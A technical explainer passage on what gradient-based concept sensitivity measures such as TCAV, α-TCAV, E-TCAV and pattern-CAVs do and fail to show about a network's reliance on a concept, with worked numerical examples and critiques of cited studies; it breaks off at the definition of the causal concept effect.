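# What gradient-based sensitivity measures reveal and hide about a model's reliance on a concept

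## What does it mean for a model to rely on a concept, and what does a gradient measure?

Gradient-based sensitivity measures estimate how a neural network's output responds to small changes in its input or internal state. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use them to study concepts that people can name, such as "striped" for an image classifier. In that example, the gradient measures how fast the score for "zebra" rises or falls as the network's internal state moves very slightly along the direction that represents stripes. A high rate can suggest that the classifier relies on stripes, meaning that changing the stripes while holding everything else fixed would change the output. Reliance is a stronger claim than a high rate of change at one point. Whether the rate supports that claim depends on the shape of the function the network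 computes and on whether the direction really represents the concept.

### Layers, activations and logits

A neural network computes in stages called layers. In the usual design, each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017, *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*). A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A layer's activation is the list of numbers it computes for one input. An image classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class, then converts the logits into probabilities. A language model computes a logit for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Researchers often track the difference between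 two of a language model's logits, such as those of "True" and "False".

Most current language models are transformers. Their layers read from and write to a shared vector called the residual stream, and each token position has its own (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). An "activation" in a language model can therefore mean the residual stream at one layer and position, or the output of a single component such as an attention head, which moves information between positions.

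### Concept directions and the directional derivative

Barez and colleagues describe a concept as a reusable unit of information that keeps its identity across contexts. Much of the work on concepts assumes that a network represents each one as a direction in activation space, and that the concept is more strongly present the further an activation extends along that direction. Their survey treats this assumption as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

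In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) find such a direction using examples of the concept, such as photographs of striped things, and a set of random photographs. They record the model's activations for both sets at one layer and train a linear classifier to tell them apart. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept activation vector (CAV). Their method, TCAV, uses derivatives along this vector to compute a score for a whole class.

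Write F(a) for the logit that the later layers compute from an activation a, and v for a concept direction of length one. The directional derivative of the logit along the concept is

S = lim (ε → 0) [F(a + εv) − F(a)] / ε = ∇F(a) · v

If we move the activation a distance ε along v and run the remaining layers, the logit changes. The limit is the value that this change divided by ε approaches as ε shrinks to zero. The dot product on the right gives the same number without moving the activation. The gradient, ∇F(a), lists the rate at which the logit changes with each number in the activation, and the dot product multiplies each rate by the matching entry of v and adds the results. With a gradient of (0.5, −1, 2) and a direction of (0.6, 0, 0.8), the derivative is 0.3 + 0 + 1.6 = 1.9, so a step of 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.019. Doubling the length of v would double the derivative without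 changing its sign, so comparing the sizes of derivatives requires vectors of equal length.

*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) notes that the two expressions agree only where the function is smooth. A ReLU network has kinks where a unit's summed input crosses zero, but an activation is almost never exactly at one.

Software computes the gradient in two passes. A forward pass runs the layers in order and stores their activations. A backward pass then starts from one chosen output number and works back through the layers using the chain rule. The rate of change between a unit and its neighbour in the next layer is the weight of their connection times the slope of the nonlinear function at its current input. The chain rule multiplies these rates along each path and adds up the products for all paths. A single backward pass gives the gradient at every layer.

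### Ablation, patching and steering

An intervention changes an activation by a definite amount while the model runs, and its finite effect is the resulting change in the output. Three kinds of intervention appear throughout the literature.

Ablation removes a component or a direction by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. To ablate a direction, one computes how far the activation extends along it and subtracts only that part.

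Activation patching replaces an activation with the value it takes on a different input. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, illustrates this with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in". A researcher replaces the fifth layer's activation with the one from "The Colosseum is in", runs the later layers, and checks whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome.

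Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations. The experimenter chooses the multiple, and so can test small or large changes, towards the concept or away from it.

### Five questions about a concept

Statements that a model "uses" or "represents" a concept can refer to any of five questions, and each has its own measurement.

| Question | Measurement that answers it |
|---|---|
| Can one decode the concept from the activations? | Accuracy of a simple classifier (a probe) on new examples |
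| How does the output respond to a tiny step along the concept direction? | Directional derivative |
| What does removing or adding the concept inside the model do? | Finite effect of ablation, patching or steering |
| How much of the output's variation across inputs does the concept explain? | Share of output variance over a stated set of inputs |
| What does changing the concept in the input do? | Output difference between inputs that differ only in the concept |

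Researchers do conflate these. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that the wording of roughly half allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supported. The figure is rough because language models did most of the labelling and agreed with one another only moderately.

Decoding is the easiest to mistake for reliance. A probe's accuracy depends only on the layers up to the activation it reads, so a probe can decode a concept that the later layers don't use. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this gap in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using a probe that separates true statements from false ones. They broke the activations down with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses an activation as a combination of many rarely active features, called latents. They then ranked the latents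 twice, by alignment with the probe's direction and by the average size of the gradient of the True/False logit difference. Only 2 of the top 16 latents appeared on both lists, and 22 of the top 200. Ablating latents that were on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13 to 27 percent of statements, depending on how many were removed. Ablating latents that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6 percent, and ablating random ones flipped 1 percent. The overlap between the lists was still far above chance, so the probe's direction was related to the answer, but it was a poor guide to which latents affected that answer.

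Patching can also change a model's prediction where probes recover little about the concept. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers, transformers that process images, on a counting task. In the middle layers, patching the positions that covered the objects flipped predictions, even though probes recovered little about the count there. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately from the same positions, but patching them no longer affected the prediction.

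A directional derivative does depend on the later layers, which is why it can be read as evidence of use. Schnoor and colleagues use the accuracy of the CAV's classifier to test whether the network encodes the concept, and the directional derivative to test whether the prediction uses it. Joshi and colleagues group CAVs with probes, as evidence of decodability, and class gradient-based attribution as associational evidence, on the same level as a correlation. That seems too severe for the derivative itself, which is the exact limit of the change in output per unit of intervention on the network as the intervention shrinks. Their narrower warning, that sensitivity at one input does not establish importance across inputs, is more convincing. Establishing that importance requires stating an intervention and averaging its effect over a stated population.

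Removal and addition come closest to the definition of reliance, since they measure how the output responds when the concept is changed. Each result applies only to the particular change tested. For example, setting a concept to zero can have a different effect from setting it to its average.

The variance share depends on the set of inputs as well as on the model. If every photograph in a collection showed equally strong stripes, stripes would explain none of the variation in the zebra logit, even if removing them would lower the logit in every photograph. Finally, editing the input changes the concept before the network processes anything, so the change can reach the output by every available route, whereas an intervention at one layer may affect only some of them. But it is hard to edit an input so that only the concept changes. Painting out a zebra's stripes, for example, also changes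 the image's contrast and texture.

### A linear case in which the measures agree

Suppose that an activation consists of two numbers, c for the concept and d for everything else, and that the later layers compute

y = 2c + d

At an input with c = 1.5, the gradient is (2, 1) and the concept direction is (1, 0), so the directional derivative is 2. Setting c to zero changes the output y by −3, whatever the value of d. The first-order estimate, the directional derivative times the change in c, is also 2 × (−1.5) = −3. If c and d vary independently across inputs, each with a variance of 1, the variance of y is 2² + 1² = 5, and the concept accounts for 4/5 of it. Editing the input to raise c by 1 without changing d raises y by 2.

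All of these numbers come from the same coefficient and support the statement that the output relies on c. Decodability does not depend on that coefficient. If the later layers computed y = d instead, a probe could still decode c perfectly from the activation, but the slope, the removal effect and the variance share would all be zero.

Measures that agree in this sense can still rank concepts differently. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a forecast of total capital, 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. An extra dollar adds almost ten times as much to the total if it goes into the second investment. But if the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 and the second $10,000. The investor would use the slope to decide where to put the next dollar, and the removal effect to see how much of the total comes from each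 investment. The variance share can also change while the slope stays the same. In the equation above, where the slope is 2, cutting the variance of c to 1/4 lowers its share from 4/5 to 1/2.

In a linear model, the slope multiplied by the size of the change gives the removal effect. Ancona and colleagues proved a general version of this. They compared four gradient-based methods with the direct removal of one input feature at a time, and asked whether each method's scores add up to the true effect of removing any group of features. The scores do so only when the model is linear, or behaves linearly on the task, and then all five methods give the same scores. In a nonlinear network, the slope at c = 1.5 may not stay the same as c falls to zero.

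The example also assumes that the researcher has the correct direction. Suppose a researcher tests (0.6, −0.8) instead of (1, 0) because c and d tended to move in opposite directions in the examples. The derivative is then 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the concept looks minor. Ablation does not expose the mistake. At c = 1.5 and d = 1, the activation extends only 0.1 along the wrong direction, and removing that part changes the output by −0.04, which is the change expected from the derivative. Both methods badly understate the model's reliance on c.

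### Why use gradients at all

If interventions measure the effect of a change directly, the case for gradients rests on cost. Patching needs a separate run of the model for each component on each prompt, as Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, point out, and their own tests include a model with tens of thousands of components per layer. Their alternative starting point is attribution patching, the first-order estimate of what patching would do. In the notation of *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), M is the output score, a is the original activation and δ is the difference that patching would introduce:

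true effect: Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

first-order estimate: Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ

The estimates for all components use the same backward pass. For connections between components, Barez and colleagues count two forward passes, one on each input, and one backward pass per prompt, regardless of the number of connections. With 10,000 connections and 1,000 prompts, that is 3,000 passes instead of ten million patched runs.

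Gradients save just as much computation for concepts. Once the backward pass has produced the gradient at a layer, scoring another direction there takes one dot product, so a researcher can test a thousand candidate concepts with barely more computation than one requires. Steering or ablating along each direction would take at least a thousand runs of the model. But a new output score, such as the logit of another class, requires a new backward pass.

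Gradients take less compute than interventions, which encourages researchers to screen many candidates with gradients and use interventions to check those with the largest estimates. Zhang and colleagues call this a strong baseline when compute is limited, but add that a large estimated effect does not mean a large error. This method will rarely check a component whose estimate is wrongly close to zero.

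## How does TCAV turn gradients into a score, and what does counting signs lose?

A directional derivative describes a single input. To describe a whole class, such as all photographs of zebras, a researcher has to combine the derivatives from many inputs. TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) does this by counting how many are positive. The resulting score is easy to read, but a derivative of 0.001 counts as much as a derivative of 10, and a small error in the concept direction can turn a weak positive into a negative.

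### From photographs to a score

To test whether stripes matter to a classifier's zebra class, a researcher first obtains a CAV for stripes at one layer, using a set of striped photographs and a set of random ones. The sets can be small. Kim and colleagues used only 30 photographs per concept from an image search engine to test the class "dumbbell", and arms scored higher than the other concepts. This fits an earlier finding that a picture generated to activate the network's "dumbbell" class included an arm holding the dumbbell.

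The researcher then takes a set of zebra photographs and computes the zebra logit's directional derivative along the CAV, S(x), for each photograph x. The TCAV score is the share of photographs for which this derivative is positive:

TCAV score = (number of zebra photographs with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra photographs)

If the derivative is positive for 83 of 100 photographs, the score is 0.83. TCAV does not change the network, and the concept does not have to be one of the network's classes or a label in its training data.

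A researcher can also replace the random photographs with examples of related concepts. For example, training a classifier to separate striped textures from dotted and meshed ones gives a relative CAV for stripes. Kim and colleagues used relative CAVs in many of their tests on two widely used image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. Some high scores were unsurprising, such as "red" for fire engines and "striped" for zebras. Others suggested bias in the training data, such as a high score for "female" in the class "apron".

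### What the significance test establishes

Even two random sets of photographs yield a CAV. To filter out meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues train many for the same concept, typically 500, each against a new batch of random photographs. They compute a TCAV score from each CAV and use a two-sided t-test to compare the mean score with 0.5. They also apply a Bonferroni correction for two hypotheses, which halves the significance threshold, so a conventional threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.025. In GoogLeNet, this procedure removed some CAVs for "dotted" that had given high scores for zebras.

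TCAV scores are compared with 0.5 because random directions score 0.5 on average. A random direction is as likely to come up as its opposite, and an image with a positive derivative along one has a negative derivative along the other. A single random direction can still score far above or below 0.5.

Rejecting 0.5 shows that the mean score over repeated draws of random photographs probably differs from 0.5, but not that the difference is large. Suppose the 500 scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error of their mean is then 0.2/√500, or about 0.009. A mean of 0.53 is more than three standard errors from 0.5, so the test rejects 0.5 even though the derivative is positive on only 53% of the images on average. Rejection also doesn't show that the CAV represents stripes rather than something that often accompanies them.

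The test also doesn't account for chance in the choice of concept photographs, because each run draws new random photographs but keeps the same concept photographs. If 30 arbitrary photographs were treated as a concept, their average activation would differ from the average over all photographs because the sample is small, and all 500 CAVs would point partly along that accidental difference. The 500 scores could then agree with one another and differ from 0.5, even though the photographs have nothing in common. A stricter test would compare the concept's scores with those of many arbitrary sets of the same size, each treated as a concept.

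The correction for two hypotheses is also too weak for a broad search. Testing 10 concepts at 10 layers requires 100 tests. At a threshold of 0.025, an average of 2.5 tests would come out significant even if every null hypothesis were true.

### The caption experiment

To check TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained networks whose reliance on a concept they could partly control. They wrote a caption into each image of a zebra, cab or cucumber. The noise level p was the probability that a random word replaced the correct caption. At p = 0, every picture of a cab carried the word "cab", and at p = 1 the captions gave no useful information about the class. They trained four networks, each at a different noise level.

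They then measured each network's accuracy on images without captions. A network that needed the captions would do worse on these images than one that had learned to recognise the pictures. Kim and colleagues treat this accuracy as an approximate ground truth. To compute the TCAV scores, they built image CAVs from photographs of each class, and caption CAVs from captioned images in which they had shuffled all the pixels outside the caption.

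TCAV scores tracked the networks' accuracy on images without captions. In the cab class, the networks remained accurate without captions at every noise level, and the image concept scored higher than the caption concept in all four networks. In the cucumber class, accuracy without captions and the image concept's score both rose with the noise level.

Kim and colleagues also asked 50 people to judge the same question from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a class's logit. Each participant saw maps from one network, trained with either no caption noise or 100 percent noise. For each class and each of two saliency methods, the participant looked at four images with their maps and rated the importance of the picture and the caption on a ten-point scale. The ratings identified the more important concept 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.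 Participants were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

The caption experiment is useful evidence because its ground truth comes from the network's behaviour on altered images, without using gradients. But accuracy without captions shows only whether the picture is enough. A network that can classify from either the picture or the caption would stay accurate when the caption is missing, even if a wrong caption would change its answer. Showing each network a cab labelled "cucumber" would have tested that directly. The experiment also compares only two concepts, a whole picture and a printed word, which are much easier to separate than stripes and the other features of a zebra. It supports using TCAV to find which of two very different cues dominates, but gives little evidence that the difference between scores of 0.7 and 0.9 is meaningful.

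The comparison with saliency maps is weaker. Participants judged importance by eye from the maps, whereas Kim and colleagues read the TCAV result directly from the numbers, and no participant saw a TCAV score. The 52 percent result shows that people could not tell from these maps what the networks relied on. It doesn't show that the pixel gradients lacked that information, or that people would have drawn better conclusions from TCAV.

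Kim and colleagues found some further support when they applied TCAV to a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, on a five-point scale. For the most severe grade, the signs that doctors use scored high. For the mild grade, a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade also scored high, and the model often misgraded mild cases as moderate. The aneurysm's high score is consistent with this error, but no one removed the aneurysms from the images to see whether the grade would change.

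### How the sign loses the size of an effect

Suppose that we compute the derivatives of five concepts on the same 100 images, using CAVs of equal length.

| Concept | Derivatives on 100 images | TCAV score | Mean derivative | Mean absolute derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.01 on all | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B | +5 on 60, −1 on 40 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| C | +5 on 50, −5 on 50 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 |
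| D | 0 on all | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | −5 on all | 0 | −5 | 5 |

Concept A has the highest possible score and concept B's score is close to neutral, but B's mean derivative is 260 times as large as A's. If the derivatives stay constant over a step of 0.1 along each concept's direction, the step raises the logit by 0.001 for A and by an average of 0.26 for B. Someone who used TCAV to choose which concept to investigate would start with A, which hardly affects the output.

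Concept C shows why a score near 0.5 is not evidence that the model ignores a concept. The logit responds strongly on every image, but in opposite directions on the two halves of the set, and the t-test would not reject 0.5. A score of 0 is also ambiguous. Schnoor and colleagues point out that it can mean the concept lowers the logit on every image, as with E, or has no effect, as with D.

Kim and colleagues chose to count signs because the resulting fraction gives one easily interpreted number for a whole class, though they mention that a different score could include magnitude. Raw magnitudes are hard to compare across layers. In ResNet-50, another image classifier, Schnoor and colleagues found derivatives of around 0.001 in an early group of layers and 0.01 in a later one, so averaging raw derivatives would make concepts look about ten times as important in the later group. Counting signs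 also prevents a few images with extreme derivatives from dominating the result.

Neither problem requires discarding magnitude altogether. A researcher can divide all the derivatives at a layer by their typical size, which still allows comparisons between concepts at that layer, or report the median derivative alongside the score. The derivatives are already available, so this adds almost no computation. A score based on output variance, such as the Sobol index, would also account for how much the concept varies across inputs.

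### Why scores near 0.5 stay unstable

TCAV scores vary between runs because each CAV depends on the random photographs in its training set. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) gives the example of a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another, which could lead to contradictory conclusions about the same concept and network.

Using more random photographs often doesn't solve this. Wenkmann and Garreau proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of a CAV falls as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. The gradient for a given image is fixed, so the variance of the derivative along the CAV also falls as 1/N. In their experiments, with N between 10 and 300, CAVs for image, text, tabular and multimodal models followed the 1/N rule, but the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant in most settings.

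The jump at zero explains the difference. Schnoor and colleagues model the derivative for one image as a normally distributed variable with mean μ and variance σ²/N. Here μ is the value the derivative would settle at with unlimited examples, and σ describes the noise from sampling. The probability that the image counts as positive is

P(S > 0) = Φ(√N · μ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If μ is 0.1σ, the probability rises from 0.84 with 100 examples to 0.999 with 1,000. If μ is 0.01σ, it rises only from 0.54 to 0.62. And if μ is zero, it stays at 0.5 however many examples the researcher adds. The derivative gets ever closer to zero, but its sign remains a coin flip. The variance of a coin flip between 0 and 1 is 1/4, the largest possible for a quantity confined to that range.

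Averaging over many zebra photographs doesn't necessarily cancel this random variation in the signs, because all the photographs share one CAV. If their gradients are similar, a slight tilt of the CAV flips many signs together. Wenkmann and Garreau call images with derivatives at or near zero "borderline points" and attribute the constant variance largely to these points.

The variance of the score can stay above a fixed level however large N gets only if some share of the images has a derivative of exactly zero along the direction the CAV converges to. If the derivatives just cluster around zero, the variance falls once N is large enough to settle their signs. For a concept with a weak effect, that can take far more than the 300 examples in these experiments.

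### Averaging CAVs or smoothing the count

The usual remedy is to average scores over several CAVs, which Schnoor and colleagues call Multi-TCAV. A researcher splits N random examples into s batches of n = N/s, trains one CAV on each batch, and averages the s scores. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of this average falls as 1/s. They recommend training several CAVs on a modest number of examples each to get a stable TCAV score, but using as many examples as possible for each CAV to get a stable direction, which matters in steering.

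Schnoor and colleagues dispute the first recommendation, because splitting the examples makes every CAV noisier and pulls the average score towards 0.5. In their model, an image's average contribution is Φ(√n · μ/σ), where n is the batch size. For μ = 0.05σ, this is 0.69 with batches of 100 and 0.94 with a single batch of 1,000. Averaging more runs makes the score more stable, but the value it settles at still depends on the batch size. Two studies of the same network can therefore report different scores for a concept if they use different batch sizes.

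Their alternative, α-TCAV, trains one CAV on all N examples and replaces the count of positive signs with a smooth curve:

α-TCAV score = average over x of 1 / (1 + exp(−α · S(x)))

An image with a large positive derivative contributes almost 1, one with a large negative derivative contributes almost 0, and a derivative of exactly zero contributes 1/2. A small fluctuation around zero now changes the score only slightly. The parameter α sets the steepness of the curve. As α grows, the score approaches the ordinary TCAV score, and as α shrinks towards zero, every image's contribution approaches 1/2. A revised version of the paper uses Φ(α · S(x)) instead, a curve of nearly the same shape.

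Schnoor and colleagues derive two values for α from their model:

α* = (1.6/σ) · √(N/(s − 1))

α† = (1.6/σ) · √N

The constant 1.6, more exactly √(8/π), aligns the curve in the formula with Φ. The first value, α*, reproduces the mean of Multi-TCAV with s batches. According to their calculations, its variance is 55 percent of Multi-TCAV's when s is 2 and about 46 percent when s is large. With the second value, α†, an image contributes the probability that its true derivative μ is positive, given the observed derivative and no prior information about μ. If the sampling noise σ/√N is 0.1 and the observed derivative is 0.02, ordinary TCAV counts the image as 1. The image contributes 0.58 with α† and 0.53 with the α* for ten batches, and both values reflect how little the observation shows about the sign better than 1 does.

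Schnoor and colleagues tested α-TCAV on ResNet-50 with three texture concepts (dotted, striped and zigzagged), using 1,000 random images and 50 repetitions. They first rescaled each concept's derivatives to a typical size of 1. With α = 1, the variance was only 8 to 13 percent of Multi-TCAV's, but the scores also moved towards 0.5. Low variance alone doesn't make a score better, since a method that always returned 0.5 would have no variance. With α = 3, the mean stayed close to Multi-TCAV's and the variance was moderately lower. The α† version gave scores further from 0.5 but with higher variance. Computing one α-TCAV score took about 2 seconds, and Multi-TCAV with 50 batches took about 11.

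In another experiment, the variance of the ordinary TCAV score stayed flat as N increased, while the variance of every α-TCAV version fell as 1/N. But the ordinary score always came from a CAV trained on 50 random examples, while the α-TCAV versions used all N. The flat variance therefore doesn't show that the ordinary score fails to benefit from more data.

Estimating σ is also difficult. The original version of the paper multiplies the standard deviation of the derivatives across a class's images by √N. But derivatives also differ between images because the network responds differently to each, and a more accurate CAV doesn't remove those differences. Inserting this estimate into the formula for α† cancels N and leaves 1.6 divided by the standard deviation across images. The curve then doesn't get systematically steeper as evidence accumulates, although a calibrated probability would require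 it to.

Smoothing can restore some of the information about magnitude, depending on how one scales the derivatives. With α = 1 and the raw derivatives from the table, concept A scores 0.50 and concept B scores 0.70, so B, which has the larger average effect, ranks first. Schnoor and colleagues recommend dividing each concept's derivatives by their root mean square, to make values of α comparable across layers and concepts. A then scores 0.73 and B scores 0.64, which reverses the order again. The division removes information about the overall size of each concept's effect. Using one common scale for all the concepts at a layer would preserve that information.

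### Disagreement between layers

A TCAV score also depends on the layer. In tests by Kim and colleagues, stripes already influenced the zebra class in early layers, whereas the effect of a race concept on the "ping-pong ball" class grew stronger towards the output. *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores at each layer with those at the penultimate layer, the last one before the weighted sums that produce the logits, to see how far they agree.

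At the penultimate layer, the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. The logit there is

F(a) = w · a + b

where w is a fixed list of weights and b a constant. The gradient is w for every input, so the directional derivative is w · v for every input too. If it is positive, all the images count as positive, and otherwise none do. The score no longer depends on the images at all. A score of 1.0 at this layer can come from a derivative of 5 or of 0.0001, and a random direction has about an even chance of reaching it.

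Averaging scores over CAVs can hide this. Aslam and colleagues tested the concept "necktie" for the class "not blond" on a dataset of celebrity faces, in which very few blond people wear neckties. In Inception V3, only an averaging step and the final weighted sums follow the last block of layers, so each CAV must score 0 or 1 at that block as well. With 30 CAVs from support vector machines, the linear classifier that the original TCAV code uses by default, the mean score there was 0.533 and the standard deviation 0.507. Sixteen scores of 1 and fourteen of 0 give these figures. Each CAV's score means that the necktie direction raises the logit on all of the photographs or on none, but a reader might take the mean of 0.53 to show that it does so on about half.

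CAVs computed from mean activations gave a score of 1.000 with no variation in the same test. Each of these CAVs is the average activation of examples with the concept minus the average of examples without it. Aslam and colleagues think this method is stable because it uses every example, whereas a support vector machine's boundary depends mainly on the few examples closest to it. Wenkmann and Garreau also recommend mean differences, which gave the most stable CAVs for a given amount of computation in their tests on tabular data.

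The choice of classifier doesn't account for all the variation, though. On images of skin lesions, using mean differences in ResNet-50 lowered the average standard deviation of the scores from 0.27 to 0.11, which is still large for a score between 0 and 1. On a synthetic dataset of geometric shapes, it didn't help. A less noisy CAV leaves fewer images near zero, but the score still jumps there. And where every score must be 0 or 1, a standard deviation of zero shows only that all the CAVs fell on the same side of zero.

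Aslam and colleagues measure agreement between two layers as 1 minus the absolute difference between their TCAV scores, averaged over concepts. With mean-difference CAVs, agreement with the penultimate layer was mostly above 0.75 for the layers just before it, but there were large exceptions. In the image classifier DenseNet-121, agreement on the face dataset was only 0.20 at the last layer before the penultimate one, so the scores differed by 0.80 on average. In ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, agreement fell from 1.00 to 0.24 over five steps back through the network. CAVs from support vector machines agreed better across layers on ImageNet, and Aslam and colleagues recommend them for such cases.

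Some of the highest agreement between layers follows from algebra. In ResNet-50 and Inception V3, the penultimate layer averages the preceding activations over positions in the image. Because averaging is linear, averaging a mean-difference CAV from the preceding layer gives the mean-difference CAV that the same examples produce in the penultimate layer. The derivatives along these two CAVs must then have the same sign, so their near-perfect agreement is weak evidence that the network treats the concept consistently across layers.

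Based on these results, Aslam and colleagues propose E-TCAV, which uses the penultimate layer's score as a stand-in for those of the last few layers. Computing this score takes only the CAV and one dot product, with no passes over the images of the class. In their measurements, this saved between 12 and 32 percent of the running time. The drawback is that the penultimate layer can't produce a score such as 0.6, as an earlier layer can when a concept raises the logit on some images and lowers it on others.

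Two layers can give different scores without either score being wrong. A derivative at an early layer includes everything the remaining layers do with the concept, while one at the penultimate layer includes only the final weighted sums. The CAVs can also differ, because researchers train a new one at each layer, and the property that best separates striped photographs from random ones at an early layer may not be the one that does so later.

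## Does the direction being tested stand for the concept?

The dot product of a gradient with a direction can be computed whether or not the direction means anything. Suppose a researcher labels a vector "striped", but it also points partly towards "grassy". The derivative along it correctly measures how the logit responds to slightly more of both, but reporting it as the response to stripes alone would be a mistake. More photographs reduce the sampling noise that makes a CAV vary between runs, but they can't correct a CAV that converges to the wrong direction.

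### Telling examples apart and following the concept

TCAV takes its direction from a classifier. This assumes that the direction that best separates striped photographs from others is also the one in which activations move when stripes appear. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) use a distinction from brain imaging to show why the two directions can differ. A filter is the classifier's weight vector, and a pattern is the shift in activations that goes with the concept. The filter responds to the concept, but its weights also cancel other variation that would make the two groups harder to separate.

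Suppose that an activation consists of two numbers and that the concept adds (1, 0) to it. Strong noise adds the same random amount to both numbers, so it lies along (1, 1). The first number alone is a poor guide to the concept because the noise swamps it. Subtracting the second number from the first cancels the noise, so the classifier's weights point along (1, −1), even though the concept never changes the second number. If the logit's gradient is (1, 2), the derivatives are

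along the true shift: (1, 2) · (1, 0) = 1

along the classifier's weights: (1, 2) · (1, −1) = −1

Adding more of the concept raises the logit, but TCAV would count this image as negative. If every image had the same gradient, the TCAV score would be 0 instead of 1.

The classifier's accuracy does not show whether its direction matches the true shift. Suppose the shared noise has a variance of 4 and each number also has independent noise with a variance of 0.1. If the noise is normally distributed and the two groups are equally large, a classifier along (1, −1) is right about 87 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for one along the true shift.

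A least-squares classifier has weights proportional to

w = Σ⁻¹ (μ₊ − μ₋)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the mean activations with and without the concept, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within the groups. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ steers the weights away from noisy directions. Pahde and colleagues reverse the regression, predicting the activations from the concept label instead of the label from the activations. For a concept that is either present or absent, this gives

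v = μ₊ − μ₋

This vector, called the pattern-CAV, is the same mean-difference CAV that other researchers recommend because it varies less between runs. In the example, the noise has the same mean in both groups, so subtracting one group's mean from the other's removes it and leaves (1, 0).

The two kinds of CAV are the ends of a continuum. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, show that ridge regression, a linear method with a penalty λ on large weights, approaches the mean difference as the penalty grows. In the example, the penalty in effect adds λ to both variances, and the weights become proportional to (4.1 + λ, −4). With the gradient (1, 2), the derivative changes from negative to positive when λ exceeds 3.9. The value of λ, which many users would leave at its default, can therefore determine whether a concept appears to raise or lower the logit.

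### Comparing the directions in trained networks

Pahde and colleagues tested which direction is closer to the concept in real networks by creating pairs of images that differed only in the concept. They put timestamps on photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of children's hands, and changed single body parts of computer-drawn birds. The difference between a pair's activations shows how the concept moved the activation for that image. Pattern-CAVs aligned better with these differences than filter-CAVs did in all 13 convolutional layers of the image classifier VGG16 and on all three datasets. Filter-CAVs were better at distinguishing images with the concept from images without it. Rescaling the activations before training improved the filter-CAVs, but they still aligned less well than pattern-CAVs.

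Pahde and colleagues also used the drawings of birds, from a dataset called FunnyBirds, to test TCAV itself. They defined ten classes, each by exactly one part, such as a particular wing or beak, and chose all the other parts at random. An accurate network has to use the defining part, so its TCAV score should be far from 0.5. With pattern-CAVs, the scores were as far from 0.5 as possible, at 0 or 1, in the classifiers VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0. Filter-CAVs fell short of this maximum distance in both. In ResNet18, every kind of CAV reached it.

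This supports pattern-CAVs, but the measure is weak. Scores of 0 and 1 are equally far from 0.5, so a CAV that pointed the wrong way for every image would also get the best possible result. The scores also cover only parts that the network must use, so a method that gave every direction an extreme score would do just as well. That may have happened in ResNet18, since even a random direction must score 0 or 1 if Pahde and colleagues read the activations after its last block.

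Their retraining experiments are more convincing because they test behaviour. Pahde and colleagues trained networks on skin images in which some melanomas carried a timestamp, so the networks learned to treat the timestamp as a sign of cancer. They then trained each network further with a penalty on the squared directional derivative along the timestamp's CAV. If the CAV points the right way, the penalty should make the network less sensitive to timestamps. With a timestamp on every test image, ResNet18's accuracy was 0.54 before the correction, 0.59 after a correction with a filter-CAV from a support vector machine, and 0.73 with a pattern-CAV. However, accuracy on clean images fell from 0.84 to 0.76. On the X-rays, the filter-CAV did better with the same architecture, raising accuracy on brightened images from 0.48 to 0.73, compared with 0.67 for the pattern-CAV.

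### When another concept comes along

Taking the difference in means removes only variation unrelated to the concept. If most of the striped photographs show animals on grass and most of the others don't, the difference also includes grass, so stripes are confounded with grass. Pahde and colleagues leave separating correlated concepts to future work.

Pattern-CAVs are better when the distracting variation is independent of the concept, but a filter may be better when it accompanies the concept. Suppose the concept adds (1, 0), a companion adds (0, 1), and the companion appears in 90 percent of the examples with the concept and 10 percent of those without it. The pattern-CAV is the mean difference, (1, 0.8). If the logit depends only on the companion, with a gradient of (0, 1), the derivative along the concept should be zero. Along the mean difference, scaled to length one, it is 0.62. A least-squares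 classifier's weights are a filter. With independent noise of variance 0.01 in each number, the classifier relies almost entirely on the first number, which indicates the concept more reliably, and the derivative along its weights, also scaled to length one, is only 0.08. With a noise variance of 0.1, it rises to 0.39.

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, measured how far confounding can mislead TCAV. They define the causal concept effect of a concept C on a classifier f as

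CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

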